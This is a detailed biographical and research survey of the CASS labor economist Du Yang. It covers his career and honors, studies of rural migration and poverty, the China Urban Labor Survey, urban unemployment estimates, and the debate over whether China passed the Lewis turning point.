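# Du Yang: career and work of a Chinese labor economist

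## Education, posts, collaborators and honors

Du Yang (都阳, born 4 April 1971) is a Chinese labor economist and the director of the Institute of Population and Labor Economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) in Beijing. Much of his research is about which farm households send members to work in cities, what these migrants earn, and what happens to wages as fewer new migrants arrive. He also writes on poverty, economic growth and, more recently, labor-saving technology. His name appears in English as both Du Yang and Yang Du. Several other people share the romanized name, but the characters 都阳 or a CASS address can help identify his papers.

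### CASS and the Institute

CASS is the Chinese state's national research body for the social sciences. The government picks its leaders. For example, China Economic Net reported in *李雪松任中国社会科学院副院长* that the State Council, China's cabinet, had made Li Xuesong a vice president. CASS's institutes cover subjects from ancient history to international finance, and it also acts as a think tank for the government. The two roles overlap, as they did in September 2018 at a session of its "national high-end think tank forum" in Shanghai, held to mark forty years of economic reform. According to the conference summary, *发展经济学在中国* (2019) ("Development economics in China"), more than 30 scholars and experts spoke, some of them from Harvard, Oxford and the World Bank, and the audience of over 300 included people from policymaking departments.

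The Institute is the part of CASS that studies population and work. It runs the China Urban Labor Survey, a household survey repeated in large cities since 2001. Ministries also commission studies from its staff. Zhou Xiaoguang, who heads the Institute's think tank office, led preparatory research for the agriculture ministry on rural public services under the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), according to UCASS's *Profiles of Master and Ph.D. Supervisors* (2025), a staff guide from CASS's university.

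Du has also submitted policy reports to the State Council and to ministries. Shanghai Academy's *Du Yang* (2018) credits them with "a positive effect on the preparation of China's employment policies". The Shanghai Academy is not an independent source, since CASS runs it jointly with the city government, and its profile of Du names no specific report or policy. Officials probably read his reports, but an outsider cannot tell what they changed as a result.

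His newspaper articles are easier to follow. In August 2026, *Study Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published Du (2026), *实施就业优先战略的重点任务* ("Key tasks in carrying out the employment-first strategy"). The article mostly explains and supports the government's new five-year employment plan, but Du also wants the ministries that manage the economy to watch job growth as closely as they watch output, prices and the capital market. Otherwise, he warns, the country could hit its growth target while the labor market gets no better. Articles like this are useful for learning what Du thinks officials should do next, but not for judging whether existing policy has worked, because he does not set out to test it.

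### Hukou and rural migrant workers

*Hukou*, one of two terms that appear in nearly everything he has published, is China's household registration, which ties many public benefits to a person's registered place and to rural or urban status. Huang, Ma and Shi (2023), in *劳动力配置效率与中国经济增长* ("Labor allocation efficiency and China's economic growth"), classify hukou by sector, as agricultural or non-agricultural, and by geography, as local or non-local to the city where the person lives. An office worker who moves from a small city to Shanghai is disadvantaged only by having a non-local hukou, while a villager who takes a factory job there is also disadvantaged by having an agricultural one.

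A rural migrant worker has rural hukou but works away from the home village, usually in a city. Such workers can take city jobs, but they do not get the full set of public services that registered residents get. A CASS scholar attributes the problem to public goods being supplied differently to people "based on household registration status". The scholar's essay appears in translation in *户籍制度是跨越中等收入陷阱的重大挑战* ("Hukou as a major obstacle to escaping the middle-income trap"), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

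Hao, Sun and colleagues (2020) report in *The effect of migration policy on growth, structural change, and regional inequality in China* that China had 300 million internal migrant workers by 2015. Huang and colleagues cite official monitoring reports in which the yearly increase in rural migrant workers fell from 12.45 million in 2010 to 2.41 million in 2019.

In July 2014 the State Council told local governments to relax the rules for moving one's hukou. Mao, Wang and Zhang (2025) studied the effects in *户籍制度改革对城镇居民家庭消费的影响* ("The effect of hukou reform on the consumption of urban households"), using five rounds of a national household finance survey from 2013 to 2021. Households that had exchanged rural hukou for urban raised their spending per person by 13 to 15 percent. The reform seems to have done little for rural migrant households, whose spending showed no significant effect, and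 the paper calls for better public services and job training for them. Junsen Zhang and Jia Wu similarly report in *The Chinese labor market, 2000–2024*, an August 2025 summary for IZA World of Labor, that rural migrants still face significant barriers to settling in cities permanently and that many have been going home.

### Education and posts

Du received his doctorate from Zhejiang University, in the eastern city of Hangzhou, in 1999. Sources disagree about the field. His profile at IZA, an international network of labor economists, and the 2025 UCASS guide list it as economics, but his UCASS faculty page lists it as management. Both could be right if his subject was agricultural economics, which China's official list of degree subjects puts under management. The first of his main books listed in the UCASS guide, a study of how farm households in poor areas supply labor, would fit that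 subject, but none of the three profiles mentions agricultural economics. They also don't give his earlier degrees, the title of his thesis or the year he joined CASS.

None of his profiles gives appointment dates either, so the order of his posts has to be inferred from the age of the profiles. IZA, which he joined in November 2012, describes him as chief of the Institute's division of labor and human capital, deputy director of CASS's research center for human resources, and a member of the Institute's academic committee. His biography at UNTANGLED, a European research project on how technology, globalization and aging affect labor markets, also lists the first two posts. The project began in 2021, but the biography may reuse older text.

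By August 2018, when the Shanghai Academy created its page, he was assistant to the Institute's director. The page also lists him as head of a "Labor and Employment Research Office", which may be the labor and human capital division under another name. The earliest profile that lists him as director is the 2025 UCASS guide. Newspaper bylines from June and August 2026 confirm that he held the post that year. The June byline is on Du (2026), *用好人才资源优势释放发展动能* ("Using the advantage in human talent to release the forces of development"). He was therefore probably promoted to director between 2018 and 2025. No appointment date or record of a term as deputy director has been found.

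The June byline also lists Du as a researcher at the CASS center for the study of Xi Jinping Thought, the party's current official doctrine. The article, published in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, starts from the language of a party plenum before turning to Du's own subject, the size and schooling of China's workforce. This mixture is ordinary for the head of a CASS institute writing in the state press, though a foreign reader may find it odd.

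Outside the Institute, Du supervises doctoral students at UCASS's School of Applied Economics. According to UCASS, he is editor-in-chief of *Studies in Labor Economics* (劳动经济研究). IZA lists him as editor of the *Journal of China Labor Economics*, but it is unclear whether this is a different journal or a loose translation. The Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research now coordinates the IZA network, which grew up around an institute in Bonn that is in liquidation. Du has also been a consultant to the World Bank, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the OECD, and the UCASS guide also lists the Asian Development Bank.

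In UNTANGLED he worked on the large-scale economic analysis and the final policy work, and sat on the project's general assembly. These connections help explain why much of his research is in English. They also mean that foreign economists and funders have seen his work closely, which matters for a scholar whose employer is part of the state.

### Cai Fang, Wang Meiyan and other co-authors

Du's most important collaborator is Cai Fang, an economist who led the Institute before him, though not necessarily just before. Cai, born in 1956, took his doctorate at CASS's graduate school in 1989. China Vitae, a database of Chinese public figures, lists him as director of CASS's "Institute of Population Studies" from 1998, evidently the same body under an earlier name. A later résumé, *CAI Fang*, on the website of RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, lists him as head of both the Institute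 and the human resources center where Du was deputy director, so he was probably Du's superior at both for some years.

Cai rose beyond the Institute to become a vice president of CASS, and he sat on the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, according to *蔡昉简历*, a short biography from Tsinghua University's business school. Du spent an important part of his career working with Cai.

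Cai and Du wrote two books on labor with Wang Meiyan, another economist at the Institute. Tsinghua SEM lists both among Cai's co-authored works, and UCASS lists them among Du's main publications. The first is *The Political Economy of Labor Mobility* (劳动力流动的政治经济学), which Chinese economists usually cite as Cai, Du and Wang, 2003. The second, usually cited as 2005, is about the transformation and development of China's labor market. Tsinghua SEM and UCASS order the words in its Chinese title differently.

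The first book gives a broadly political explanation of why China kept people from moving for so long. Planners in the 1950s wanted cheap food and cheap labor to build heavy industry, and hukou kept farmers on the land. After the reforms began, city governments had a new reason to keep the system, because it shielded their residents from competition for jobs. On this view, hukou weakens when the interests behind it weaken, and a decree alone is not enough. The second book describes the labor market that developed despite these restrictions, as the state stopped assigning jobs, state firms laid off workers and migrants arrived from the countryside.

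In July 2026, Cai again argued that much of China's past productivity growth came from labor moving out of farming and into cities, and that this source is now running down (Cai 2026, *蔡昉：拥抱人工智能，必须投资于人*, "Cai Fang: to embrace AI, we must invest in people"). Years earlier, he and Du had used wage data to study whether China had passed the Lewis turning point, the stage at which surplus farm labor runs short and unskilled wages begin to rise.

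Du's other early co-authors studied rural poverty. He wrote *Migration and Rural Poverty in China* (*Journal of Comparative Economics*, 2005) with the economists Albert Park and Wang Sangui. More recently he has published with younger colleagues at the Institute, including Cheng Jie and Qu Yue, his co-authors on a 2024 paper. It is hard to tell from outside who did what on such papers, so it would be a mistake to credit Du alone with their findings.

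### Honors

Du won a first prize in economics in the third Hu Sheng Youth Academic Award in 2003, according to UCASS. He was 31 or 32 at the time. The award is for research by young scholars and is named after a historian who was president of CASS until 1998. The Shanghai Academy also lists the China Youth May Fourth Medal among his honors, without giving a year. The Communist Youth League and the All-China Youth Federation give the medal to outstanding young people in any field.

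The same profile lists two awards from CASS, also without years. One, for excellent research achievements, is given for particular publications, sometimes long after they appear. The UCASS guide, for example, lists a third prize in 2014 for a colleague's 2007 article. The other is for policy reports and advice to decision-makers, and CASS gives it often. One economist in the UCASS guide has won it 17 times, and another has won two first prizes and eight third prizes. Du's policy award is fair evidence that his own academy liked his reports, but rather weaker evidence that they changed anything in government.

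UCASS lists Du as a winner of the sixth round of the Zhang Peigang prize in 2016. The prize rewards work in development economics and is named after a Chinese pioneer of the field. The organizers honored nine scholars for five works at a ceremony in Beijing on 19 November that year, according to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The 6th Peigang Zhang Development Economics Excellence Achievement Prize* (2016). That notice does not list the winners and mentions Du only as a speaker at the accompanying forum, but nothing in it contradicts the UCASS entry. With nine winners for five works, he may well have won for a work he wrote with others. Cai had won the second round.

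Du also holds three national honors: a place in the "New Century Hundred-Thousand-Ten Thousand Talents Project", the title of national young and middle-aged expert with outstanding contributions, and a special allowance from the State Council. The first two may be a single honor, since another economist in the UCASS guide received them together in 2017. Several other CASS economists in the guide also have the allowance.

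## Household surveys of migration and city labor markets

Migration can reduce rural poverty only if poor households can send someone away and that person earns enough to help the household. Du studied both conditions with Albert Park and Wang Sangui in their 2005 paper, *Migration and rural poverty in China*, using two household surveys from counties that the government had designated as poor.

The National Bureau of Statistics runs the larger of the two, the China Poverty Monitoring Survey. From 1997 to 2001 its interviewers returned each year to the same households, about 50,000 in total, across all the designated counties. (The paper gives the number of counties as 532 in the text and 592 in a table note.) Because the survey followed the same households, its sample grew older. Young households send the most migrants, so the survey understates both the level and the growth of migration.

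The smaller survey, the China Rural Poverty Survey, covered 442 households in six poor counties in 1997 and 582 in four of those counties, all in the west, in 2000. Only 290 households appear in both years, far too few to describe poor areas as a whole. But the interviewers asked in detail who had left and, in 2000, what even long-absent family members earned and sent home. The large survey does not show which member of a household had migrated. It counts as a migrant any household worker who lived away from home for work during any part of the past year, such as two months on a building site.

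### Who leaves a poor village

Because migrants' earnings are part of household income, Du, Park and Wang could not simply sort households by income and count the migrants in each group. They estimated how schooling, land, household size, and the shares of workers and children related to income, then used the predicted income as an index of each household's endowments, in place of reported income. They concede that this reduces the problem but does not remove it.

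Migration roughly follows an inverted U when plotted against the index. In 1997 about 20 percent of the poorest households had a migrant. The share rose with endowments, peaked just above the poverty line, which was then 640 yuan per person a year, and fell among better-off households before rising again at the very top. A likely explanation is that the poorest households lack a spare worker, schooling or the money for travel and job search, while better-endowed ones can find work near home. Each additional worker did roughly double the odds that a household had a migrant.

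By 2001 the share of the poorest households with a migrant had risen to about 27 percent, so migration was becoming more open to them. In the poor counties of the northwest, the share of all households with a migrant rose from 18.8 to 32.4 percent in four years, while in the southwest it stayed near 22 percent.

In 2000 the interviewers also asked villagers what most affected decisions to migrate. For men, the most common answers were that the farm needed them (26 percent) and that they lacked education or skills (25 percent). For women, 46 percent said that mothers were unwilling to leave their children. Fewer than 2 percent named the lack of an urban hukou in either case. Yet hukou is central to the 2003 book that Du wrote with Cai Fang and Wang Meiyan. The two can be reconciled because the question was about leaving the village, while hukou does much of its harm after a migrant arrives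 in the city and needs a school or a pension. The authors also warn that people may not mention conditions they take for granted.

### What a migrant adds to household income

In the large survey, households with a migrant had incomes per person about 12 percent higher than households in the same village with similar endowments but no migrant. Migration may not have caused that gap, since energetic or well-connected families may both earn more and send more people away. The survey followed the same households over time, which made it possible to compare changes in income with changes in migration. This comparison removes the effect of family traits that stay fixed, but not of events that affect both income and migration. If a failed harvest cuts a family's income and pushes a son to look for work in the same year, migration will appear to raise income less than it did.

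They dealt with this by using an instrument, a variable that shifts the chance of migrating but has no other path to the household's income. Theirs was the number of migrants per household in the same village a year earlier, leaving out the household in question. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. People who have already left can tell their neighbors where the jobs are and help them settle, so a household in a village with many earlier migrants is more likely to send one itself.
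2. The household did not choose its neighbors' past decisions. Its own energy or bad luck this year therefore cannot have caused them.
3. The authors estimate how strongly the village's earlier migration predicts the household's own. Ten more migrants per hundred households raised the chance by about 2.7 percentage points.
4. They then relate income only to the part of migration that the village network predicts, and ignore the part that may reflect the household's own circumstances.

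The method's weak point is its assumption that the network affects income only through migration. A new road could have helped the neighbors leave and also raised the price a farmer gets for his crops, and the road's effect on income would then be counted as an effect of migration. Poor land or bad weather would bias the result the other way, by driving neighbors out while lowering everyone's income. Migrants from other households may also send gifts to relatives who have no migrant of their own. The paper lists all of these possibilities as reasons for caution. Comparing households only within the same county and year controls for shocks that hit a whole county, but not for a road to one village. The statistical tests show that the network predicts migration very well, but they do not show that it is a valid instrument.

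Using the instrument, the authors estimate that having a migrant raises income per person by 8.5 percent when they compare income levels and by 13.1 percent when they compare changes. They prefer the second figure if fixed differences between households are the main worry, but it is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.2 points and a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 23 percent. Estimates without the instrument were 9.6 and 9.9 percent, and it is reassuring that such different methods gave similar answers.

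The effect on poverty was much smaller. Using the 13.1 percent figure and the official poverty line of 630 yuan, the authors calculated that 15.4 percent of people in the 2001 sample would have been poor if nobody had migrated, compared with the actual rate of 14.4 percent. Only about a fifth of the households that would have been poor without migration had a migrant.

In a hypothetical village, 20 households would be poor without migration, five with incomes of 600 yuan per person and fifteen with 500. Having a migrant raises income by 13 percent, which takes a 600-yuan household to about 680 yuan, above the poverty line, but a 500-yuan household only to 565, still below it. If one of the 600-yuan households and three of the 500-yuan households have a migrant, the number of poor households falls from 20 to 19. If all 20 had one, it would fall to 15. So only four of the 19 households still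 in poverty are poor because they have no migrant.

The real sample shows a similar pattern. In the authors' simulation, the poverty rate would fall to 11.3 percent if every household had a migrant. That figure is probably too low, because the simulation leaves out the fall in city wages that so many new arrivals would cause.

The smaller survey gives a more favorable picture of families with migrants. In 2000 their migrants earned 2,907 yuan on average and sent home about a third of it. With this money, the poverty rate among the other family members fell from 67 to 49 percent, while the migrants' own rate rose from 17.5 to 27.8 percent. These figures assume that the family at home would have worked just as much without the money, which may not be true.

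Other researchers have found that migration benefits poorer households more. Zhu and Luo (2010), in *The impact of migration on rural poverty and inequality*, used a 2002 survey from Hubei province, in central China, and found that households short of land were more likely to migrate and that poorer ones gained disproportionately. De Brauw and Giles (2018), in *Migrant Labor Markets and the Welfare of Rural Households*, found that as migration became easier, poorer households increased their participation more than others, and consumption grew more in households that had been relatively poor. Du, Park and Wang had found no statistically significant difference in income gains between poor and non-poor households. Location may partly explain the disagreement, because households short of land in Hubei may still have had more workers and better connections than the poorest families in a remote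 western county.

Du returned to the subject twelve years later in *Rural Labor Migration and Poverty Reduction in China* (Jia, Du and Wang 2017), published in *China & World Economy*. The paper concluded that migration had become less effective at reducing poverty and that the country urgently needed new approaches. The earlier paper suggests a reason. If the households able to send a worker have already done so, those still poor will increasingly be the ones with nobody to send, such as the old, the sick and families with small children, and more job openings in Shanghai will do little for them.

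### The China Urban Labor Survey

The China Urban Labor Survey (CULS) covers the cities to which migrants move. The Institute began it in 2001, during mass layoffs at state firms. In *Measuring informal employment in urban China*, Wu, Du and Park (2019) put the number laid off between 1998 and 2002 at about 60 million, most of whom found new work in the informal sector. Official statistics were poorly suited to tracking these workers. The project team describes the survey's purpose more broadly, as recording how city labor markets change and giving researchers and policymakers data on individuals and households. Further waves followed in 2005, 2010, 2016 and 2023.

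The first wave took place in Shanghai, Shenyang, Wuhan, Xi'an and Fuzhou between November 2001 and January 2002. *Life-Skills, Schooling, and the Labor Market in Urban China* (Giles, Hannum and colleagues, 2003) describes how households were sampled. In each city, the team chose 70 neighborhood clusters for local residents and aimed to interview about ten households in each. For migrants, it drew a separate sample of 60 communities, using the 2000 census to see where migrants lived, and then picked households from the records of neighborhood committees, the lowest level of city administration. Migrants who had not registered were missing from these records and could not be selected. They were mostly short-term migrants, whom a village survey counts if they leave home for a few weeks.

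The team's monitors revisited a tenth of the households and earned bonuses for catching invented interviews. Interviewers who falsified answers were not paid.

In 2002 researchers returned to the same households and gave a 30-minute test of reading and arithmetic. Among workers with the same schooling, a test score one standard deviation higher was associated with wages 11.4 percent higher for urban residents and 7.9 percent higher for migrants. For migrants, only the arithmetic questions had a statistically significant link with pay. Years of schooling therefore don't fully measure what employers pay for, and what they leave out differs between the two groups.

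By 2023 the survey covered eight cities, with Guangzhou, Chengdu and Guiyang added to the original five. The project team describes the design in its wave report, *理解中国城市劳动力市场* (2024) ("Understanding China's urban labor market"). The team first drew 381 neighborhood committees, giving those with more residents a higher chance of selection. Within each neighborhood, it divided buildings into two groups, depending on whether migrants made up at least a tenth of households, and drew buildings from both. It then listed the households in those buildings as local or migrant and chose at random from each list, usually 14 or 15 local households and 10 migrant households per neighborhood. Without separate lists, a random draw in some neighborhoods would have included hardly any migrants. Weights restore the groups to their true proportions.

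The result was 9,122 household questionnaires and 26,145 individual ones. Of the individual questionnaires, 21,007 cover household members in the usual sense, and 5,138 cover children of the household who live elsewhere.

Household questionnaires cover housing, spending, and income from transfers and property. Individual questionnaires cover past and present jobs, skills used at work, schooling, pensions and health insurance, the effects of the pandemic, and time use. The survey also includes a small experiment on question wording. People born in odd-numbered months could answer "average" when asked how satisfied they were with life, and 72 percent said they were satisfied or very satisfied. Among those born in even-numbered months, who had no middle option, the share was 87 percent.

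It is hard to establish how much of this is Du's work. Giles and colleagues credit the design and fieldwork of the 2001 wave to the Institute, in consultation with scholars from the University of Michigan and Michigan State University, but name no individuals. Du visited Michigan with Ford Foundation money in these years, and Park taught there, so some involvement is plausible but unproven. No document found so far assigns him a role in the 2005, 2010 or 2016 waves. The 2023 report, signed only by the project team, appeared in *Studies in Labor Economics*, the journal Du edits, and he now directs the Institute that runs the survey. Credit for the CULS should go to the Institute, with Du as one of its senior economists.

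### How many city workers were unemployed?

The survey's most striking early use was in other researchers' work on unemployment. Around 2000, the official unemployment rate counted only people who had registered as unemployed with local governments. Labor surveys generally use a different test, which Lu and Feng (2025) set out in an appendix to their history of the urban labor market, *中国城镇劳动力市场的演变* ("The evolution of China's urban labor market"). Under this test, people are unemployed if they did no paid work in the survey week, have recently looked for a job and could start one soon. Those who have stopped looking are out of the labor force, and a laid-off worker who drives a taxi is employed, regardless of official status.

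In *What is China's True Unemployment Rate?*, Giles, Park and Zhang (2005) used an internationally comparable definition to estimate an unemployment rate of 14.0 percent among permanent residents of five large cities in 2002. The official rate was still below 4.5 percent in 2003.

The CULS covered four provincial capitals and Shanghai, which do not represent all of urban China. Han and Zhang (2007) raised this objection in *Wages, Participation and Unemployment in the Economic Transition of Urban China*. They used data for Beijing and five provinces from the government's Urban Household Survey, which also covers small and middle-sized cities. They found that unemployment rose from 2.8 percent in 1996 to 8.2 percent in 2001, while CULS estimates rose from 7.2 to 12.7 percent. They argue that smaller cities suffered less from the restructuring of state firms, so the CULS probably overstates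 unemployment in the country's cities as a whole.

That criticism is fair, but city size may not explain the whole gap. Han and Zhang counted as employed anyone who had worked for pay on at least one day of the year. A man who lost his job in February and spent the next ten months looking for another would count as employed. They also acknowledge that the CULS has information on job search that their own data lack. Neither survey was designed to measure national unemployment, so Han and Zhang's figure is probably too low, and the five-city figure is too high for the whole country.

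Giles, Park and Zhang combined the CULS with the 2000 census, rather than treating their cities as typical, to estimate a national unemployment rate for permanent urban residents. It rose from 6.1 percent in January 1996 to 11.1 percent in September 2002. *Long Run Trends in Unemployment and Labor Force Participation in China* (Feng, Hu and Moffitt, 2015) used broader data and estimated a similar average of 10.9 percent for 2002 to 2009. The official average was less than half as high, according to *Official Statistics Understate Chinese Unemployment Rate* (2015), a digest from NBER, the American research organization that issued the paper. In VoxChina, Feng, Hu and Moffitt criticized earlier survey estimates, including that of Giles, Park and Zhang, for covering only selected regions and a few years, though their own result lends some support to the earlier national estimate.

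Migrants make all these unemployment rates harder to interpret. Quartz's *China's unemployment rate is much higher than the government says it is* noted that Feng, Hu and Moffitt's data leave out rural migrant workers, who by then may have been as much as half of the urban workforce. Including them would probably lower the rate, because migrants who cannot find work often go home and are no longer counted in city statistics. When Giles, Park and Zhang included temporary residents, their national estimate for September 2002 fell from 11.1 to 7.3 percent. The lower figure better describes the people then living in cities, but it leaves out unemployed migrants who had gone back to their villages.

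An unemployment rate between 8 and 11 percent for permanent urban residents around 2001 and 2002 seems reasonable, and the official figure was clearly too low. According to IZA World of Labor, the government has based its urban unemployment rate on survey data since 2018, and this rate is higher than the old registered rate.

### Migrants and locals in 2023

The project team makes the same point about representativeness as Han and Zhang did. Each city's sample represents that city, and the averages in the 2024 report describe only eight large cities. The team says in the report that the data should not be used to infer the state of the national urban labor market.

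Within those cities, rural migrants worked 52.8 hours a week in 2023, against 44.3 for locals. They took home 6,570 yuan a month, about 17 percent less than locals' 7,889 yuan. Dividing average pay by average hours gives an hourly gap of roughly 30 percent.

Schooling accounts for some of the difference. More than half of employed rural migrants had no more than a junior secondary education, compared with 17 percent of locals. Migrants from other cities were about as likely as locals to have a university degree, and they earned more than locals, at 9,275 yuan a month. Graduates from other cities can evidently earn high pay without a local hukou.

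The difference in social insurance was even larger. Among people who were working or retired, 91 percent of locals belonged to the pension scheme for urban employees, but only 52 percent of rural migrants did. One in five rural migrants had no pension coverage.

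## Wage and productivity studies of China's labor supply

A lasting rise in migrants' pay can be a sign that the supply of rural workers is running out. In 2011 Du and Cai Fang argued that China had reached this stage. Other economists studied roughly the same years and found tens of millions of villagers who might still move. The disagreement matters for policy because a country can let low-wage factories close if it is short of workers, but still needs those jobs if it has idle farmers.

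### The Lewis model

The development economist W. Arthur Lewis published the model behind this debate in 1954. Athukorala and Wei (2015), in *Economic Transition and Labour Market Dynamics in China*, describe it as an economy with a traditional sector, mostly small farms, and a modern sector of firms that hire for profit. Growth then proceeds in steps:

1. The traditional sector has more people than it has work for. Families share what they produce, so everyone lives near subsistence, however little their own labor adds.
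2. Modern firms can hire these people at a fixed wage slightly above subsistence, enough to cover the higher cost of city life.
3. The firms reinvest their profits and hire more workers. Wages stay flat because more villagers are willing to come at the same pay.
4. Eventually the surplus runs out. A firm that wants another worker must now offer more than that worker adds on the farm, and unskilled wages start to rise. This is the Lewis turning point.

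The prediction applies only to unskilled workers. Engineers' wages can rise while farm labor is still plentiful, so average city wages are a poor test. Unskilled wages can also rise for reasons unrelated to the surplus, such as a higher legal minimum or better crop prices.

### The wage evidence

In *Wage increases, wage convergence, and the Lewis turning point in China*, Cai and Du (2011) reported that wages had risen dramatically since 2003 for migrants, hired farm workers and workers in every non-farm sector. The increase for farm workers is the most telling, because a farmer who pays more for harvest help is probably competing with factories for workers, whereas a factory may raise pay to keep trained staff.

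They also argued that unskilled wages were catching up with skilled ones. Part of their evidence was a comparison of migrants with urban residents in the 2001 and 2005 waves of the CULS, covering about 1,500 migrants and 3,400 urban workers. The growth rates below are calculated from the hourly wages given by Athukorala and Wei.

| | 2001 | 2005 | Total rise | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
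| Migrants (yuan per hour) | 3.5 | 4.6 | 31% | 7.1% |
| Urban residents (yuan per hour) | 5.7 | 6.8 | 19% | 4.5% |
| Migrants' pay as a share of residents' | 61% | 68% | | |

City prices rose about 5 percent over these four years, so inflation explains little of either increase. But the gap in yuan was the same in both years, at 2.2 yuan an hour.

The argument also involved returns to education, the extra pay that goes with more schooling. While unskilled workers are plentiful, firms can hold their pay down and compete only for educated workers. Once unskilled workers run short, their pay rises and returns to education shrink. Cai and Du examined how much these returns contributed to wage differences and how that changed, and concluded that skilled and unskilled wages had converged. However, a fast-growing supply of graduates could also shrink the returns, even without a shortage of unskilled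 workers.

They concluded that China had passed "what can be called the Lewis turning point in the industrial sector". This claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests, since surplus labor could remain in other sectors.

Another of Du's papers complicates the evidence. In *Minimum Wage Regulation in China and Its Applications to Migrant Workers*, Du and Pan (2009) used the same two survey waves but looked at monthly pay. Their figures, as reported in *The Puzzle of Migrant Labour Shortage and Rural Labour Surplus in China* (Knight, Deng and Li 2010), show that migrants' monthly wages rose by 11 percent and urban residents' by 19 percent, so migrants fell further behind. Wages fell by about 4 percent after inflation for migrants with junior secondary schooling, who made up more than half the total, while the raises went to better-educated migrants.

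Shorter hours could reconcile the two results, but only if migrants' working week had fallen from about 72 hours to the 61 recorded in 2005. More likely, the papers also differed in which workers they counted or how they averaged. Either way, the CULS is weak evidence for convergence in these years. Knight and colleagues cite papers that Du co-wrote on both sides of the question.

In agriculture ministry surveys that Knight and colleagues cite, migrants' real wages fell in 2004, rose by about 10 percent in 2006, grew slowly for two years and then rose by 17 percent in 2009. If there was a turning point, these figures suggest it came closer to the end of the decade than to 2003.

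### Surplus labor in the countryside

The issue of *China Economic Review* that carried Cai and Du's paper also carried two papers that found China still had plenty of surplus labor. In one, *Has China run out of surplus labour?*, Golley and Meng (2011) used surveys of migrants, city residents and villagers. They found that rising living costs had offset most of the growth in migrants' earnings between 2000 and 2009, and that the gap with urban workers had widened. People who worked only in farming averaged 154 days of farm work in 2008, about half a full working year.

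They also objected that the CULS comparison sampled homes, so it missed many migrants in factory dormitories and on building sites, and that it did not allow for changes in workers' skills. Missing the dormitories distorts the estimate of wage growth only if pay there grew at a different rate, which it may have. Meng's slides for *Has China Run Out of Surplus Labour?* include payroll data from seven Guangdong factories, where pay for comparable workers was barely higher in 2004 than in 2000. Those seven volunteered from the 32 selected, so they may not be typical either.

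In the same journal issue, Knight and colleagues accepted that wages had risen. In national household surveys, migrants' real wages grew by 13.7 percent a year between 2002 and 2007, or 12.5 percent after allowing for changes in age, schooling and other traits. Yet migrants' average wage fell from 70 to 63 percent of the average for urban residents.

To count the workers who might still leave, they estimated how age, sex, schooling, family and land affected a villager's chance of migrating, then applied the result to people who had stayed. More than 80 million of them had a predicted chance of at least 30 percent, a range in which many others had migrated. These 80 million resembled migrants, but some surely had good reasons to stay that the survey did not record.

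Other estimates start from farm productivity. Ryoshin Minami and Xinxin Ma used provincial data to estimate how much one more farm worker adds to output. Where that was less than a subsistence wage, they defined the surplus as the number of workers who would have to leave farming for the two to become equal. Athukorala and Wei report that, by this measure, the surplus fell from 72 percent of the farm workforce in 1993–1997 to 44 percent in 2003–2008.

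Cai and Wang Meiyan had reached a much smaller number by working out how many days of labor China's crops and animals required. They put the farm workforce at 255 million and the number needed at 180 million, a surplus of 75 million. But this assumed that a full-time farmer works 230 days a year. At 320 days the surplus is 125 million, and at 180 days it is 25 million. Knight and colleagues reasonably reject the method, since farmers may work few days because there is too little for them to do.

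Du and Wang (2010) had already defended the shortage view in *Discussions on potential bias and implications of Lewis turning point*. They argued that slower population growth and a fast-growing economy now dominated the labor market, and blamed some of the disagreement on misused data. They noted that the global financial crisis had interrupted the labor shortage only briefly, and that it was back by the spring of 2010. Its return is good evidence against calling the shortage a passing effect of the boom. However, a permanent barrier to migration would also make a shortage return whenever demand recovered.

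### Scarcity or barriers?

Rising migrant wages do not show whether China has run out of surplus farm labor. Firms have to pay more if no farmers are left to hire, but also if farmers are reluctant to leave families that the hukou system keeps out of the city.

Village wages are a better test. If barriers trap workers in the countryside, those workers should compete for jobs there and hold wages down, especially in the slack months. The best evidence for Du's side is *China Has Reached the Lewis Turning Point* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2011), which found instead that real wages had been rising since 2003, and at an accelerating rate even in slack seasons. One of its surveys covered villages in Gansu, a poor and remote province.

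Government support for farmers might also have raised village wages. Meng (2015), in *Harnessing China's Untapped Labor Supply*, puts farm subsidies in 2013 at about 360 yuan for each worker with rural hukou. That was about a week's pay for a migrant, too little to keep many people at home. The abolition of the farm tax in 2004 is a more plausible cause, since it came just as wages began to rise.

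The geography of the shortages also supports the view that labor was becoming scarce. Li Gang (2012) describes them as starting around the Pearl River Delta in 2004 and reaching Anhui, Henan, Shaanxi and Sichuan by 2011. Several of these provinces had long sent workers to the coast, and barriers in coastal cities would not by themselves make labor scarce in the provinces those workers came from. Li nonetheless concluded that the turning point had not arrived, because the gaps in income and productivity between the two sectors were still growing.

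Pay gaps between similar people are better evidence for barriers. Golley and Meng found that migrants earned 52 percent more a month than farm workers of the same age, sex, schooling and region, but only 15 percent more than villagers with non-farm jobs. The cost and trouble of moving could easily explain the 15 percent gap but probably not the 52 percent gap, so most of the remaining surplus labor was likely among people who only farmed.

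Many of those people were older, but their age does not show whether they were unable or unwilling to work in cities. In the 2007 survey, villagers said they stayed because they were too old, had to care for relatives or could not find outside work. A man of 45 may be too old for an assembly line, or he may be unwilling to live apart from his children. Meng reports that 34 percent of people who had ever migrated had returned to their villages. They had already shown that they could do city work, so their return suggests that something about city life pushed them out.

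Lewis proposed watching labor's share of national income, which should fall while the labor surplus lasts and rise after it runs out. In Athukorala and Wei's figures, the share fell from about 50 percent in 2000 to 40 percent in 2007. A separate series rises from 41 percent in 2007 to 47 percent in 2010. Athukorala and Wei stress that the share was still below its level of a decade earlier, but direction matters more than level in Lewis's model, and the reversal again suggests a turning point in the late 2000s. This is only supporting evidence, because labor-saving technology can also change the share.

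Ge and Yang (2011), in *Labor Market Developments in China*, doubted the whole turning-point framework. They found that wages had grown continuously in both city and countryside, with no period of flat wages for a turning point to end. Still, the evidence fits fairly well with a mixed answer, in which China by about 2010 was short of young people willing to live in the city on the terms it offered, but still had many older workers and parents who might have come if the terms had been better.

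### Minimum wages and migrant workers

Du and Pan mainly studied whether minimum wage rules reached migrants. They compared migrants' pay in the two CULS waves with cities' minimum wages. The average monthly minimum rose by 45 percent between 2001 and 2005, or 38 percent after inflation. The share of migrants earning less than the minimum also rose, from 11 to 16 percent, as the minimum increased faster than their wages.

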